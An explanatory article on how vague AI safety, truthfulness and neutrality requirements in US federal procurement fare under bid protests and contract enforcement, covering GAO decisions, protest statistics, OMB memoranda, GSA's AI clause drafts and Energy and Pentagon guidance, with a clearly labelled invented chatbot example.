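# Vague AI safety requirements in government procurement: can they survive bid protests and enforcement?

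## How does a safety requirement enter a government contract, and who can challenge it?

In the United States, federal agencies buy goods and services from private companies under a common set of rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation. A company that thinks an agency broke the rules of a competition can complain to an outside body. Agencies now buy artificial intelligence this way, and they have begun to use words such as "safe", "trustworthy", "unbiased" and "responsible" in procurement documents. There is no agreed way to measure these qualities, but officials still have to score competing offers against them, defend the scores if a loser objects, and hold the winner to them for years afterwards.

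In this invented example, a federal agency wants a chatbot that advises the public on who qualifies for benefits, which form to file and what to do after a refusal. The agency writes that the chatbot "shall be safe, trustworthy and free of harmful bias". It also announces that it will rate each bidder's "approach to safe and responsible AI". The quoted wording is invented too, though official texts on AI use much the same vocabulary.

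### From solicitation to performance

The purchase starts with a solicitation, a document in which the agency describes the chatbot it wants, sets a deadline for offers and gives the terms of the future contract. The solicitation also lists the evaluation factors, which are the qualities the agency will rate when it compares offers. Bidders can usually send in questions before the deadline, and the agency's written answers may settle what a requirement means.

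Evaluators rate each offer on every factor, often with an adjective such as "good" or "outstanding", and write down their reasons. In a best-value tradeoff, the agency may then pay more for an offer it rates higher on quality, if the deciding official explains why the extra quality is worth the money. A single adjective for "safe and responsible AI" can therefore justify a higher price. In some purchases, however, the agency has promised to take the cheapest acceptable offer. Failing a safety requirement can then eliminate a bidder, but exceeding it cannot justify a higher price. After the award, the winner builds and runs the chatbot and gets paid.

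### Four places for the word "safe"

A safety requirement can sit in four places along this path, and reviewers apply a different legal test in each.

A mandatory specification is a condition that every acceptable offer must meet, whatever its price or other strengths. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which decides most federal bid protests, describes a case involving a precise condition in its annual report to Congress (GAO, 2025). The Air Force required portable satellite terminals with a certification from an Army command. When a bidder asked whether the terminals had to be certified by the time offers were submitted, the agency answered "Yes." ATP Gov offered a fully certified terminal for about $300 million. iGov Technologies offered one for about $180 million, but it still needed modification and therefore a new certification. The Air Force chose iGov. In December 2024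 GAO sustained ATP's protest, ruling in its favor, because the Air Force had applied a different standard from the one it announced.

In that case, iGov's terminal lacked the certificate and the Air Force did not dispute it, so nobody had to argue about the meaning of "certified". With "shall be safe", there is no such fact to check. A rival can hardly prove from a written offer that the winner's chatbot will be unsafe, and an agency that rejects an offer as unsafe needs a reason beyond the word "safe" itself.

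Evaluators rate bids by degree on an evaluation factor, such as the invented agency's "approach to safe and responsible AI." For that factor, they mostly rate a written account of how the bidder means to work, covering its testing plans, staff, and handling of past incidents, so a bidder with a strong document and a mediocre chatbot could do well. If a losing bidder protests, the reviewer asks whether the ratings were reasonable and whether the evaluators kept to what the agency had disclosed. Evaluators err if they use an unstated evaluation criterion, which is a consideration that the solicitation neither disclosed nor reasonably implied.

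In procurement law, "responsibility" means a vendor's fitness to hold a contract and is unrelated to "responsible AI". The agency checks it before award by looking at matters such as finances, capacity, past performance and business ethics, and could also consider the vendor's safety record. Rivals would have little chance of contesting a favourable finding, since GAO ordinarily declines to second-guess one. The main exception is when the agency has set a specific and objective standard for the vendor, such as a named security certificate, and then ignored it. A requirement for "a trustworthy developer" would not qualify because it is neither specific nor objective. An unfavourable finding is easier to contest, and if the vendor is a small business, the Small Business Administration, a separate agency, makes the final decision on its fitness.

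A contract clause binds the winning bidder during performance. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, has had such a clause for large language models since October 2026. If the benefits chatbot starts giving worse advice to some claimants than to others, the dispute is between the agency and its vendor over what the vendor promised. Losing bidders can't protest, because GAO and the courts treat a winner's failure to do what it promised as contract administration, which is outside the protest system. ATP could protest because the shortfall was evident in iGov's offer, before any work began.

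One sentence can occupy several of these places. "Shall be safe, trustworthy and free of harmful bias" is a specification while the agency evaluates offers and becomes the vendor's promise once the parties sign. An agency may survive a protest over wording that it later cannot enforce against the vendor.

### Who can protest, where and when

A bid protest is a formal challenge to the terms of a solicitation or to an award. Only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic stake may bring one. The claimant who gets bad advice from the chatbot cannot protest, and neither can a civil rights group that finds the safety wording too weak. So the decided cases are about fairness among competitors, and only indirectly about whether a safety requirement makes anyone safer.

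GAO is part of the legislative branch. Its lawyers decide protests almost entirely on the written record (they held hearings in three cases in fiscal 2025) and must finish within 100 days. Filing a protest quickly normally pauses the contract until GAO decides. ATP missed the deadline for that pause, five days after its debriefing (the session in which an agency explains its choice to a losing bidder), so iGov kept working during the protest.

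GAO can only recommend remedies. In ATP's case it recommended that the Air Force either evaluate the offers again under the announced rule or rewrite the rule and reopen the competition. The Air Force refused, citing cost, delay and national security. GAO concluded that ATP had "no effective relief" and asked Congress to pass a private bill to repay what the company had spent on its proposal. Such refusals are rare. The Air Force's was the only one in fiscal 2025, and GAO counted none for fiscal 2026 in its November 2026 report.

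The Court of Federal Claims, which also hears contract claims against the government, can issue binding orders. A protest there brings no automatic freeze, so the protester must ask a judge for an injunction. A company that has lost at GAO can file a new protest at the court. The court received 123 protests in fiscal 2022, 169 in 2023 and 266 in 2024, according to SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* (2025), a contracting-law blog's review of the year. The court publishes no success rate. Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025) also describes protesters moving from GAO to the court, based on anecdotal evidence.

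In both forums, a bidder who objects to the terms of the competition must normally do so before offers are due. GAO's *Cinteot, Inc.* (2026) arose this way, when a company protested the terms of a request for proposals. In *BCG Federal Corporation v. The United States* (2024), at the Court of Federal Claims, a consulting company challenged a GSA solicitation. A protest after award challenges the choice of winner. GAO's *Castro & Company, LLC* (2026) began when the agency placed an order with a rival, Guidehouse. In GAO's *R&K Enterprise Solutions, Inc.*, the protester challenged the evaluation, the Air Force's decision not to hold discussions with bidders and the best-value tradeoff, and won.

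In the chatbot procurement, a bidder that thinks "safe and responsible AI" is meaningless has to object while it is still competing for the contract, when it may not want to antagonize the agency. If it waits, it can still argue that the evaluators applied the factor badly, but it probably can no longer argue that the factor was too vague to use.

### What a protester has to show

GAO asks whether the evaluation was reasonable and consistent with the solicitation and procurement law, while the court asks whether the agency acted arbitrarily, capriciously or unlawfully, or abused its discretion. Neither rescores the offers, and the results are usually similar. SmallGovCon's *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency's Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation* explains that an agency typically wins if it documents its reasoning, follows its announced terms and has a record that reasonably supports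 its choice. For instance, GAO found it reasonable for the Air Force to reject a $5.1 million roofing bid over its warranty coverage for hail and wind damage, according to Law360's *GAO Says Warranty Gaps Reasonably Sank $5M Roofing Bid*.

Under this deference, vague safety language both helps and hurts an agency. The Air Force lost to ATP because it departed from a clear rule, and it is hard to depart from a rule as loose as "safe". But an agency also has to show in writing why one offer was safer than another, and the word gives evaluators no guidance on how to do that.

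A protester must also show prejudice, meaning a substantial chance that it would have won but for the agency's error. ATP did so by naming a different, more capable terminal that it would have offered had it known that certification could wait. The Court of Federal Claims describes the standard similarly. Law360's *Air Force Must Redo Price Analysis In Construction Contract* reports that the court ordered the Air Force to redo a price analysis for a construction procurement after finding "a greater than an insubstantial chance" that the protester could become an awardee. Before award, no bidder has lost yet, so the court looks instead for a competitive injury that is more than trivial.

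Some valid complaints about AI scoring will fail because the bidder cannot show prejudice, meaning that the agency's error hurt its chance of winning. Suppose the benefits agency marked a bidder down for failing a bias test that nobody had announced. If that bidder also had the highest price and was the weakest on every other factor, correcting the safety score would not change who won, and the protest would fail.

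### How often protests succeed

GAO received 1,688 cases in fiscal 2025, of which 1,617 were protests and the rest were claims for costs and requests for reconsideration. It decided 380 on the merits and sustained 53 of those, or 14%. Its figures for five years follow.

| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Merits decisions | Sustained | Sustain rate | Effectiveness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 | 14% | 52% |
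| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 | 16% | 52% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 | 31% | 57% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 | 13% | 51% |
| 2021 | 1,897 | 581 | 85 | 15% | 48% |

The bulge in 2023 came largely from one big procurement that drew numerous protests, as Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* notes.

The last column, the effectiveness rate, matters more to a company deciding whether to protest. It is the share of protests in which the protester got "some form of relief from the agency", in GAO's words as quoted in Bradley's *Inside GAO's 2025 Bid Protest Report* (2025). That relief may follow a ruling from GAO, but far more often the agency voluntarily takes corrective action, reopening some part of the competition instead of defending the award. Applied to the 1,676 protests that GAO closed in fiscal 2025, the 52% rate gives roughly 870. Sustained decisions can account for only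 53 of them. The sustain rate leaves out the rest, and it probably also reflects a selection effect, because agencies tend to concede their weakest cases and defend the ones they expect to win. Covington's *GAO's Annual Bid Protest Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) also treats the effectiveness rate as the more informative number.

A protester that obtains relief may still not get the contract, because the agency can evaluate the offers again and pick the same winner. GAO also counts docket numbers rather than procurements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Deciphering the GAO's Bid Protest Statistics for FY 2022*, so several protests against one award each add to the total.

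In fiscal 2025, the most common grounds for sustaining a protest were unreasonable technical evaluation, unreasonable cost or price evaluation, and unreasonable rejection of a proposal. A dispute over an AI safety rating would most naturally fall under technical evaluation. Agencies do not have to give reasons when they take corrective action in response to a protest and, according to GAO, they do not, so the number that have done so over a vague criterion is unknown.

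Protesting may also have become riskier. The 2026 defence authorization act contains a "loser pays" provision that would penalise some unsuccessful protesters, according to Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025).

### Vague or ambiguous

Lawyers call a term vague when it sets no clear standard and ambiguous when it has two or more reasonable readings.

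Bidders who protest a vague term argue that they cannot tell what the agency wants and so cannot compete on an equal footing. In GAO's *Federal Acquisition Services Team OASIS JV, LLC* (2020), a company objected to criteria that included "strong business practices" and an ability to "transcend beyond the status quo", as quoted in a summary by PubKGroup, a procurement-law publisher. GAO denied the protest because the criteria were intelligible and informed vendors of the basis for the evaluation. Agencies can evidently use quite imprecise terms and still defeat a protest.

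A protester who argues that a term is ambiguous must identify two definite meanings for it. Law360's *GAO Rejects Protest Over DHS Geospatial Services Award* reports that GAO rejected a claim that a Secret Service solicitation left the meaning of "quoter" unclear, brought by a protester that had relied on a subcontractor's work in its proposal. When a term does have two reasonable readings, the deadline for raising the ambiguity depends on how visible it was. A patent ambiguity is obvious enough that a bidder must raise it before offers are due. A latent ambiguity comes to light only when the two sides discover that they read the term differently, and a bidder may raise it then.

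In the chatbot requirement, "safe" is vague because it doesn't specify how many wrong answers per thousand are too many, or how bad a wrong answer has to be. "Free of harmful bias" is arguably ambiguous as well. One bidder might take it to require equally accurate advice for claimants of every race, sex and age, and spend its money on measuring that. Another might take it to forbid demeaning or slanted language, and build filters. A chatbot could pass either test and fail the other. If the agency meant the second and the first bidder learns this only at the debriefing, that bidder's protest will depend on whether it should have noticed the problem when it first read the solicitation.

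## What do current AI safety and ethics requirements say?

Since July 2025, the White House, GSA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon have all issued wording that agencies can draw on when buying AI, mostly for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Nearly all of it concerns truthfulness and political neutrality. The wording on safety mostly allows the government to test for it or requires vendors to report on it, and rarely requires vendors to promise it outright.

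### The two Unbiased AI Principles

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. The order sets two Unbiased AI Principles for language models. It applies directly to agencies, and to vendors only through their contracts with agencies.

The "truth-seeking" requirement is that a model "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". The model must also prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

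Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) notes that the order's one example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

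"Truthful" is a vaguer requirement for some products than for others. An official could check most of the benefits chatbot's replies against the benefit rules, although the order does not set how many wrong replies make a model untruthful. There are no comparable rules for checking a model's explanation of what caused a war.

Neutrality is harder, partly because the order covers both how models behave and what developers intend. A tester can look for a slant in a model's answers, but the answers alone cannot prove that the developer intended it. A model that picked up an unplanned slant from its training text would break the rule that models must be neutral tools but comply with the rule for developers. The order also makes an exception for judgments that are "readily accessible". A vendor that publishes the standing instructions it gives its model arguably meets that condition, and so may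 be able to comply by disclosing a slant instead of removing it.

### What agencies must collect from vendors

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells agencies how to carry out such orders. Its general memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22 of April 2025, covers matters such as data rights, privacy and a preference for American products. In December 2025, OMB issued a second memorandum on the two principles, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

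Since that date, every solicitation or order for a language model must contractually require compliance with the principles. Agencies should also add these requirements to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they use an option to extend one. The rules do not cover national security systems or models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence, but Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to those systems and to check those models before use. M-26-04 lapses in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

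Vought set no pass mark for truthfulness or neutrality. Agencies must instead obtain "sufficient information from the vendor to determine whether that LLM complies". At a minimum they must ask for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer separates appropriate from inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, meaning a summary of matters such as training, known risks and test scores
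- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox.

An established developer probably has most of this on its website already. An agency may ask for more if the planned use calls for it, and Vought mentions public-facing models as a likely case, which would include the benefits chatbot. The agency can then ask how the vendor trained the model, what instructions it runs on, which outputs its safety filters block, and what changes were made to satisfy a foreign regulator. It can also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, the controls available to the customer, and any changes an intermediary has made to another company's model.

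Only this longer list names bias tests, and even there the vendor chooses the test. Vought also concedes that an agency buying through a reseller depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate.

Agencies collect these documents to check compliance, but a footnote in the memorandum also lets them use the documents to compare offers if the solicitation contains relevant evaluation factors. The same model card can therefore be a pass-or-fail item in one purchase and raise a bidder's rating in another. An agency that grades the cards without announcing a factor that covers them risks a protest that it used an unstated evaluation criterion.

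Vought adds that agencies "should" identify relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". The stated purpose is to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation, though the label may also affect liability for fraud. "Should" is weaker than the "must" used for the contractual requirements themselves. The sentence refers to the requirements "in (a) and (b)", which most naturally means the two disclosure lists. On that reading, OMB wants agencies to label handing over the documents as material, and the memorandum leaves open whether being truthful and neutral is material too.

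### The GSA clause in three versions

GSA manages the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which agencies order commercial products, so a clause it adopts can apply to many federal purchases. GSA published a first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026 with the notice of an upcoming Schedule update, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). When companies asked for more time, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and left the clause out of the update.

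The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the Unbiased AI Principles. It went further than the executive order by applying the principles to AI systems in general, not only to language models, and by omitting the exception for judgments that a user requests or can see.

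Under the draft's most contentious term, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. M-26-04 requires agencies to collect a vendor's acceptable use policy, and this draft would have stopped the vendor from enforcing much of it against the government. The draft did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A vendor would probably have had to switch off a filter that blocked certain requests, but could have kept refusals the model had learned in training. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, a law firm's commentary on the draft, warned that removing or softening safety protections "risks unsafe AI deployments".

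GSA's draft also let an agency use its own benchmarks to test the live system at any time for safety, truthfulness and bias, as well as for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government". The agency did not have to show the vendor the benchmarks or explain its methods. It could suspend the system until "performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", and if it terminated the contract over the principles, the vendor owed reasonable decommissioning costs. The draft did not require the vendor to promise that its system would be safe. The word "safety" appeared in only one other place, where the vendor had to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that weakened "safety guardrails".

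GSA published a second draft of its proposed clause, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. This version covered only language models. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that it also dropped "commercial efforts". Contractors would therefore have had to ensure compliance, and could have been in breach however hard they had tried. Other terms were more favourable to contractors. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a cap on decommissioning liability, protection for trade secrets, and written notice with a chance to fix problems before a termination for cause.

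Civil liberties groups and software companies both objected to the principles. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, in comments with the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Upturn, urged GSA to remove the "ill-defined" requirements, as EPIC (2026) reports. The coalition credited GSA with deleting a provision that would have required outputs for "all lawful purposes". BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) called implementing the principles infeasible. BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked GSA to limit the duty to "commercially reasonable efforts" and to use widely available tests in place of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". BSA's members would gain from lighter duties, but its complaint that most of the obligations depend on measures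 only the original developer controls is consistent with Vought's own remarks about resellers.

Other industry groups also wanted clearer terms. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked GSA to clarify the principles and exempt good-faith choices about training data. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the government's narrower licence to use the product but wanted a clearer scope and a phased start (PSC, 2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected.

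The clause was also vague about which purchases it covered. The June draft exempted contracts where the language model was "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, observed that the limits of the draft's exceptions "are not self-defining". BSA gave the example of a work management platform whose AI features the customer can turn off without affecting the contract. It expected officials to decide the "purpose" of such a purchase case by case, with unpredictable results.

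### The clause now in force

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September 2026 as a class deviation, a departure from its acquisition regulation that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on 19 October. GSA (2026) directs its acquisition staff to follow deviation text instead of the codified regulation. Another Wiley alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, gives 6 November as the planned date for adding the clause to Schedule contracts, in an update called Refresh 34.

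*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the term "Unbiased AI Principles" has mostly gone, and so has the ban on encoding partisan or ideological judgments. A contractor must now "use reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual prompts and to prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The same sentence adds "and must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Because of the second "must", a reader cannot tell whether reasonable efforts are enough on that point too, or whether every overconfident answer is a breach. Read literally, the sentence also requires the contractor, not the model, to acknowledge uncertainty. Because the sentence has competing readings, it is ambiguous as well as vague in the terms of protest law.

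Between June and October, GSA softened what the vendor promises but did not reduce the government's powers in the same way. The disputed words remain mainly in the list of things agencies may test for: bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government". Agencies may now suspend use of the model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems. GSA did cap a contractor's decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order.

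The final clause sets deadlines for several duties. A contractor has seven calendar days to report a "material change that materially increases" bias in outputs, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes outputs less truthful. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. Before replacing a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company decides to retire the model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the replacement. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice gives no advance warning. The rule may also reward inattention, because a contractor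 that never tests for bias after an update may never identify a change it must report.

GSA cut the list of "unbiased AI principles" from the clause. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal with "Hallelujah" and said the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Her relief may be premature, because contractors must still hand over, on request, documents and testing methods that relate to the principles. Vendors now have to look up what the principles mean in the executive order or in M-26-04.

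EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that an agency could use the term to exclude vendors whose content it dislikes. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries expects "significantly fewer harmful effects" from the pared-back clause, but says officials could still interpret "objectivity" and related terms broadly enough to impose a political agenda on vendors. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw "many improvements" but said some obstacles for companies remained. GSA's spokesperson said the agency had worked to "clarify definitions and contractor obligations, and improve commercial workability".

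That description seems fair for the effort standard, but it fits less well with "other factors determined by the Government", which GSA carried over word for word from the March draft.

### The Energy Department and the Pentagon

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 2026 instruction to contracting officers, is the closest real counterpart to the invented chatbot solicitation. It applies where AI is a predominant part of the purchase, but not yet to the contracts under which outside organizations run the department's laboratories. Solicitations should include evaluation criteria on "responsible AI and risk mitigation capability", which closely resembles the invented "approach to safe and responsible AI". The department defines responsible AI as "fair, accountable, transparent, robust, and beneficial to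 society", a definition made up of five other value terms. It notes that people in government often use "trustworthy AI" interchangeably with "responsible AI". A bidder can learn from these definitions which topics to write about, but very little about what standard to meet.

In more concrete parts of the letter, the department also says that solicitations should state minimum accuracy and performance thresholds and require a plan for bias testing, but it leaves the figures to be set for each purchase.

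The department's own contract clause defines neutrality in testable terms. By default, the system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint." The contractor must run evaluations such as prompt-pair tests, in which a tester might ask the same question about two opposing parties and compare the answers. At least once a year, unless the government sets another interval, the contractor must confirm that the system still complies.

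The contractor warrants only that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual outputs, but it must "ensure" that default answers do not promote or disadvantage any viewpoint, which makes it responsible for the result. Taken literally, the neutrality requirement conflicts with truth-seeking, because a correct answer about the age of the Earth disadvantages the viewpoint that the Earth is 6,000 years old. The contractor must also test against "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which does not make clear who writes the tests. A careful bidder would notice this on a first reading, so it is probably a patent ambiguity.

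The Energy Department's clause also settles the question about materiality that OMB left open. It makes compliance with both the principles and the disclosure duties material and a condition of payment. If the contractor does not comply, the department can issue a notice, set a period for correction and then withhold payment or suspend parts of the system.

The Pentagon followed on 20 October 2026. Harper reports that John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy office, sent acquisition leaders three templates: a form for choosing the right disclosures, instructions to bidders, and contract language. Compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but each military department or agency may tailor the wording to the risk of the purchase. Tenaglia's guidance also suggests defining key terms in the contract. This flexibility lets a careful office write a precise requirement, but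 a vendor that sells one model to several commands may face a different definition of "neutral" in each contract.

### Which words are vague, and which are only demanding

Companies complained about vague and burdensome duties together, but the two cause different legal problems. A requirement may be costly or unwelcome, but it is not vague if vendors can tell what they have to do. The federal texts contain five main types of wording.

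| Type of wording | Examples | Vague or only demanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined value words | "truthful", "objectivity", "ideological dogmas", "responsible AI" | Vague |
| Effort standards | "commercial efforts", "reasonable efforts", "best efforts" | Vague about how much work is enough |
| Reserved discretion | testing for "other factors determined by the Government"; suspension "at any time" | The testing power is vague; the suspension power is only demanding |
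| Disclosure duties | acceptable use policy, model card, results of bias tests | Mostly only demanding |
| Dated notice duties | 7 days for a harmful change, 72 hours for a material violation | The deadline is clear; the event that triggers it is vague |

Effort standards give a vendor some protection, since a wrong answer from the chatbot does not by itself prove a lack of effort. They also make offers hard to compare. One bidder might budget for a permanent team of testers and another for a single check before launch, yet both would promise "reasonable efforts". Unless the agency asks in the solicitation what each bidder will do, the bidder with the cheaper plan has a price advantage.

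The phrase "other factors determined by the Government" is less risky for an agency in a contract clause than among the evaluation factors. In a clause, it gives the agency a power over a vendor that has already accepted the terms. If evaluators ranked offers on such factors, they would risk using an unstated evaluation criterion.

The seven-day notice period is easy to apply, but the trigger for notice is unclear. Whether an update "materially increases" bias depends on how bias is measured, and neither the executive order nor M-26-04 provides a measure. Two contractors could see the same shift in the same model, and one could report it while the other dismissed it as noise.

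Disclosure duties are the easiest to apply during a competition. If a solicitation makes a model card mandatory and an offer omits it, the agency can reject the offer for a reason that anyone can check, as with iGov's missing certificate. But a vendor satisfies the duty by handing over the card, even if the card reports poor results on a bias test. An agency that wants to prefer the better model still needs an evaluation factor or a minimum score.

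## Which AI purchases can be protested at all?

A company can challenge a phrase such as "safe and responsible AI" only if GAO or the Court of Federal Claims has the power to hear the complaint, and for many AI purchases neither does. The agency may have used an agreement that sits outside the ordinary procurement rules, placed an order too small to protest, or added the wording to a contract the vendor already held. A company that never bid may also lack standing, the legal right to bring the case. A vague term can survive in such deals because nobody could challenge it.

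### Agreements outside procurement law

Congress lets some agencies, chiefly the Pentagon, use other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules. The agency and the vendor negotiate the terms, so a standard clause binds the vendor only if they include it. The Pentagon uses these agreements mainly for research and prototypes. If a company wins a prototype agreement through competition and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can usually buy the finished product from that company without another competition.

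The Pentagon used other transaction agreements when it began buying from the leading AI developers. In mid-2025 it signed prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. If a fifth developer had lost out because officials thought its models less "responsible", it could not have asked GAO to review the scoring. GAO hears protests about procurement contracts, and it does not count an other transaction agreement as one. It will normally consider only whether the agency was entitled to use such an agreement, and the challenger has to raise that point before proposals are due. PubKGroup's *GAO Can’t Hear Protest Involving Development of COVID-19 Care Network* reports that GAO refused to hear System Architecture Information Technology's protest of a solicitation issued under other transaction authority.

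Judges at the Court of Federal Claims still disagree about whether the court can hear protests over prototype agreements. By statute, it can hear objections to a legal violation "in connection with a procurement or a proposed procurement". On a narrow reading, this excludes a prototype agreement, which is by definition not a procurement contract. On a broader reading, a prototype meant to lead to a purchase is already a step in a procurement. The Court of Federal Claims (2025) dealt with one of these disputes when Telesto Group challenged how the Army had run the prototype phase of a business-systems program. A developer in a similar position has to pay to argue jurisdiction before it knows whether a judge will review its safety score.

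Even in an ordinary competition, the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 33* bars GAO protests against actions the government takes under a particular authority to limit disclosure of information.

### The Army's xTechScalable competition

Whether a prize contest can be protested depends on what the winners can go on to compete for. In December 2023 the Army announced the xTechScalable AI competition, which invited small businesses to propose ways of defending against attacks involving AI. In the first round they submitted short concept papers, which the Army scored on six criteria: introduction, problem and solution, potential for impact, viability of the technology and concept, viability of the company, and quality of the proposal. The top eight would each receive $10,000 and go on to the second round. Up to four companies could eventually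 propose research contracts of up to $2 million each.

The Army received 133 valid papers and ranked the one from ARiA, a small Virginia company, 20th. ARiA protested the day it heard the result. It accused the Army of using "improper, inconsistent, and arbitrary criteria" and said the judges' scores varied so widely that they were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. It wanted GAO to consider inter-rater reliability, which measures how closely judges agree when they rate the same thing. Much of its complaint concerned Valid Eval, the online tool the Army used to collect and rank the papers.

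The Army argued that GAO had no jurisdiction over a round that awarded only cash. GAO rejected that argument in *ARiA* (2024) because the early rounds also decided who could compete for the eventual contract. GAO had declined to hear a protest over a Federal Trade Commission prize contest in 2013, but that contest was not meant to lead to a contract.

GAO still dismissed the protest, without deciding whether the scores were consistent. The Army had disclosed in the announcement that it would use Valid Eval, so GAO concluded that ARiA should have objected before the January 2024 closing date. ARiA said it had learned the details only from documents the Army produced during the protest, but GAO answered that a protester "need not await perfect knowledge" before protesting.

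ARiA's remaining complaints failed because it never explained how its paper met the six criteria, what ratings the paper deserved, or how better ratings would have moved it from 20th place into the top eight. ARiA had no lawyer, which may be part of the reason.

The deadline is reasonable for objections to a scoring tool that every entrant can see, but it is harder on a company that objects to disagreement among the judges, since there are no scores to compare until after the deadline. ARiA might have done better to argue, criterion by criterion, that particular ratings were unreasonable, instead of challenging the tool. The dismissal is weak authority for an agency that wants to defend erratic scoring of AI proposals, because GAO never ruled on whether the Army's scoring was erratic.

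### Orders too small to protest

Agencies often buy AI by placing an order under a larger contract that one or more companies already hold. A task order buys services and a delivery order buys goods. Federal law restricts protests over both, and the limits depend on the agency and the contract.

| Type of order | Protest at GAO | Protest at the Court of Federal Claims | Change GSA proposed in July 2026 |
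|---|---|---|---|
| Defence order | Above $35 million | No | None |
| Civilian order | Above $10 million | No | Raise the GAO threshold to $35 million |
| Order under GSA's Multiple Award Schedule | Any value | Any value | Apply the $35 million threshold |

The defence figure comes from the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, which Congress amended in December 2024 to raise the threshold from $25 million. The civilian figure comes from a parallel section. Under both sections, the threshold does not apply to a protest that an order increases the scope, period or maximum value of the underlying contract. That exception would seldom help a bidder who complains that "trustworthy" has no clear meaning.

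Congress gave GAO exclusive jurisdiction over protests that depend on the dollar thresholds, so a company that loses there cannot try again in court. MAG Aerospace tried in February 2026, after GAO denied its protest over a $96 million Army order for network support. OrangeSlices' *New challenge of $96M Army Network Modernization (NetMod) Technical Support contract dismissed* (2026) reports that the court had dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction by 9 March.

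An agency can also stay under the threshold with a purchase that later grows. PubKGroup's *Protester Challenged a Sole-Source Task Order* describes ManTech's protest of an Army order, from when the defence threshold was $25 million. GAO dismissed the protest because the order's base value was below the threshold and its optional extensions did not count toward it. By the same reasoning, a small AI pilot with large options to expand could escape review.

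Below the threshold, agencies still have legal duties to be clear. For a defence order above $5 million under a contract held by several companies, the agency must normally give them "a clear statement of the agency's requirements" and disclose the significant factors it expects to consider. The statement of work must also clearly specify what the vendor has to do. A $20 million order scored on an unexplained "responsible AI" factor might well breach these duties, but no bidder could protest on that ground. A bidder could complain to an ombudsman, a senior agency official who must be independent of the contracting officer.

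GAO attributed about a fifth of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 (359 of 1,737) to its jurisdiction over task orders. That count does not include any disputes that never reached GAO because the order was too small.

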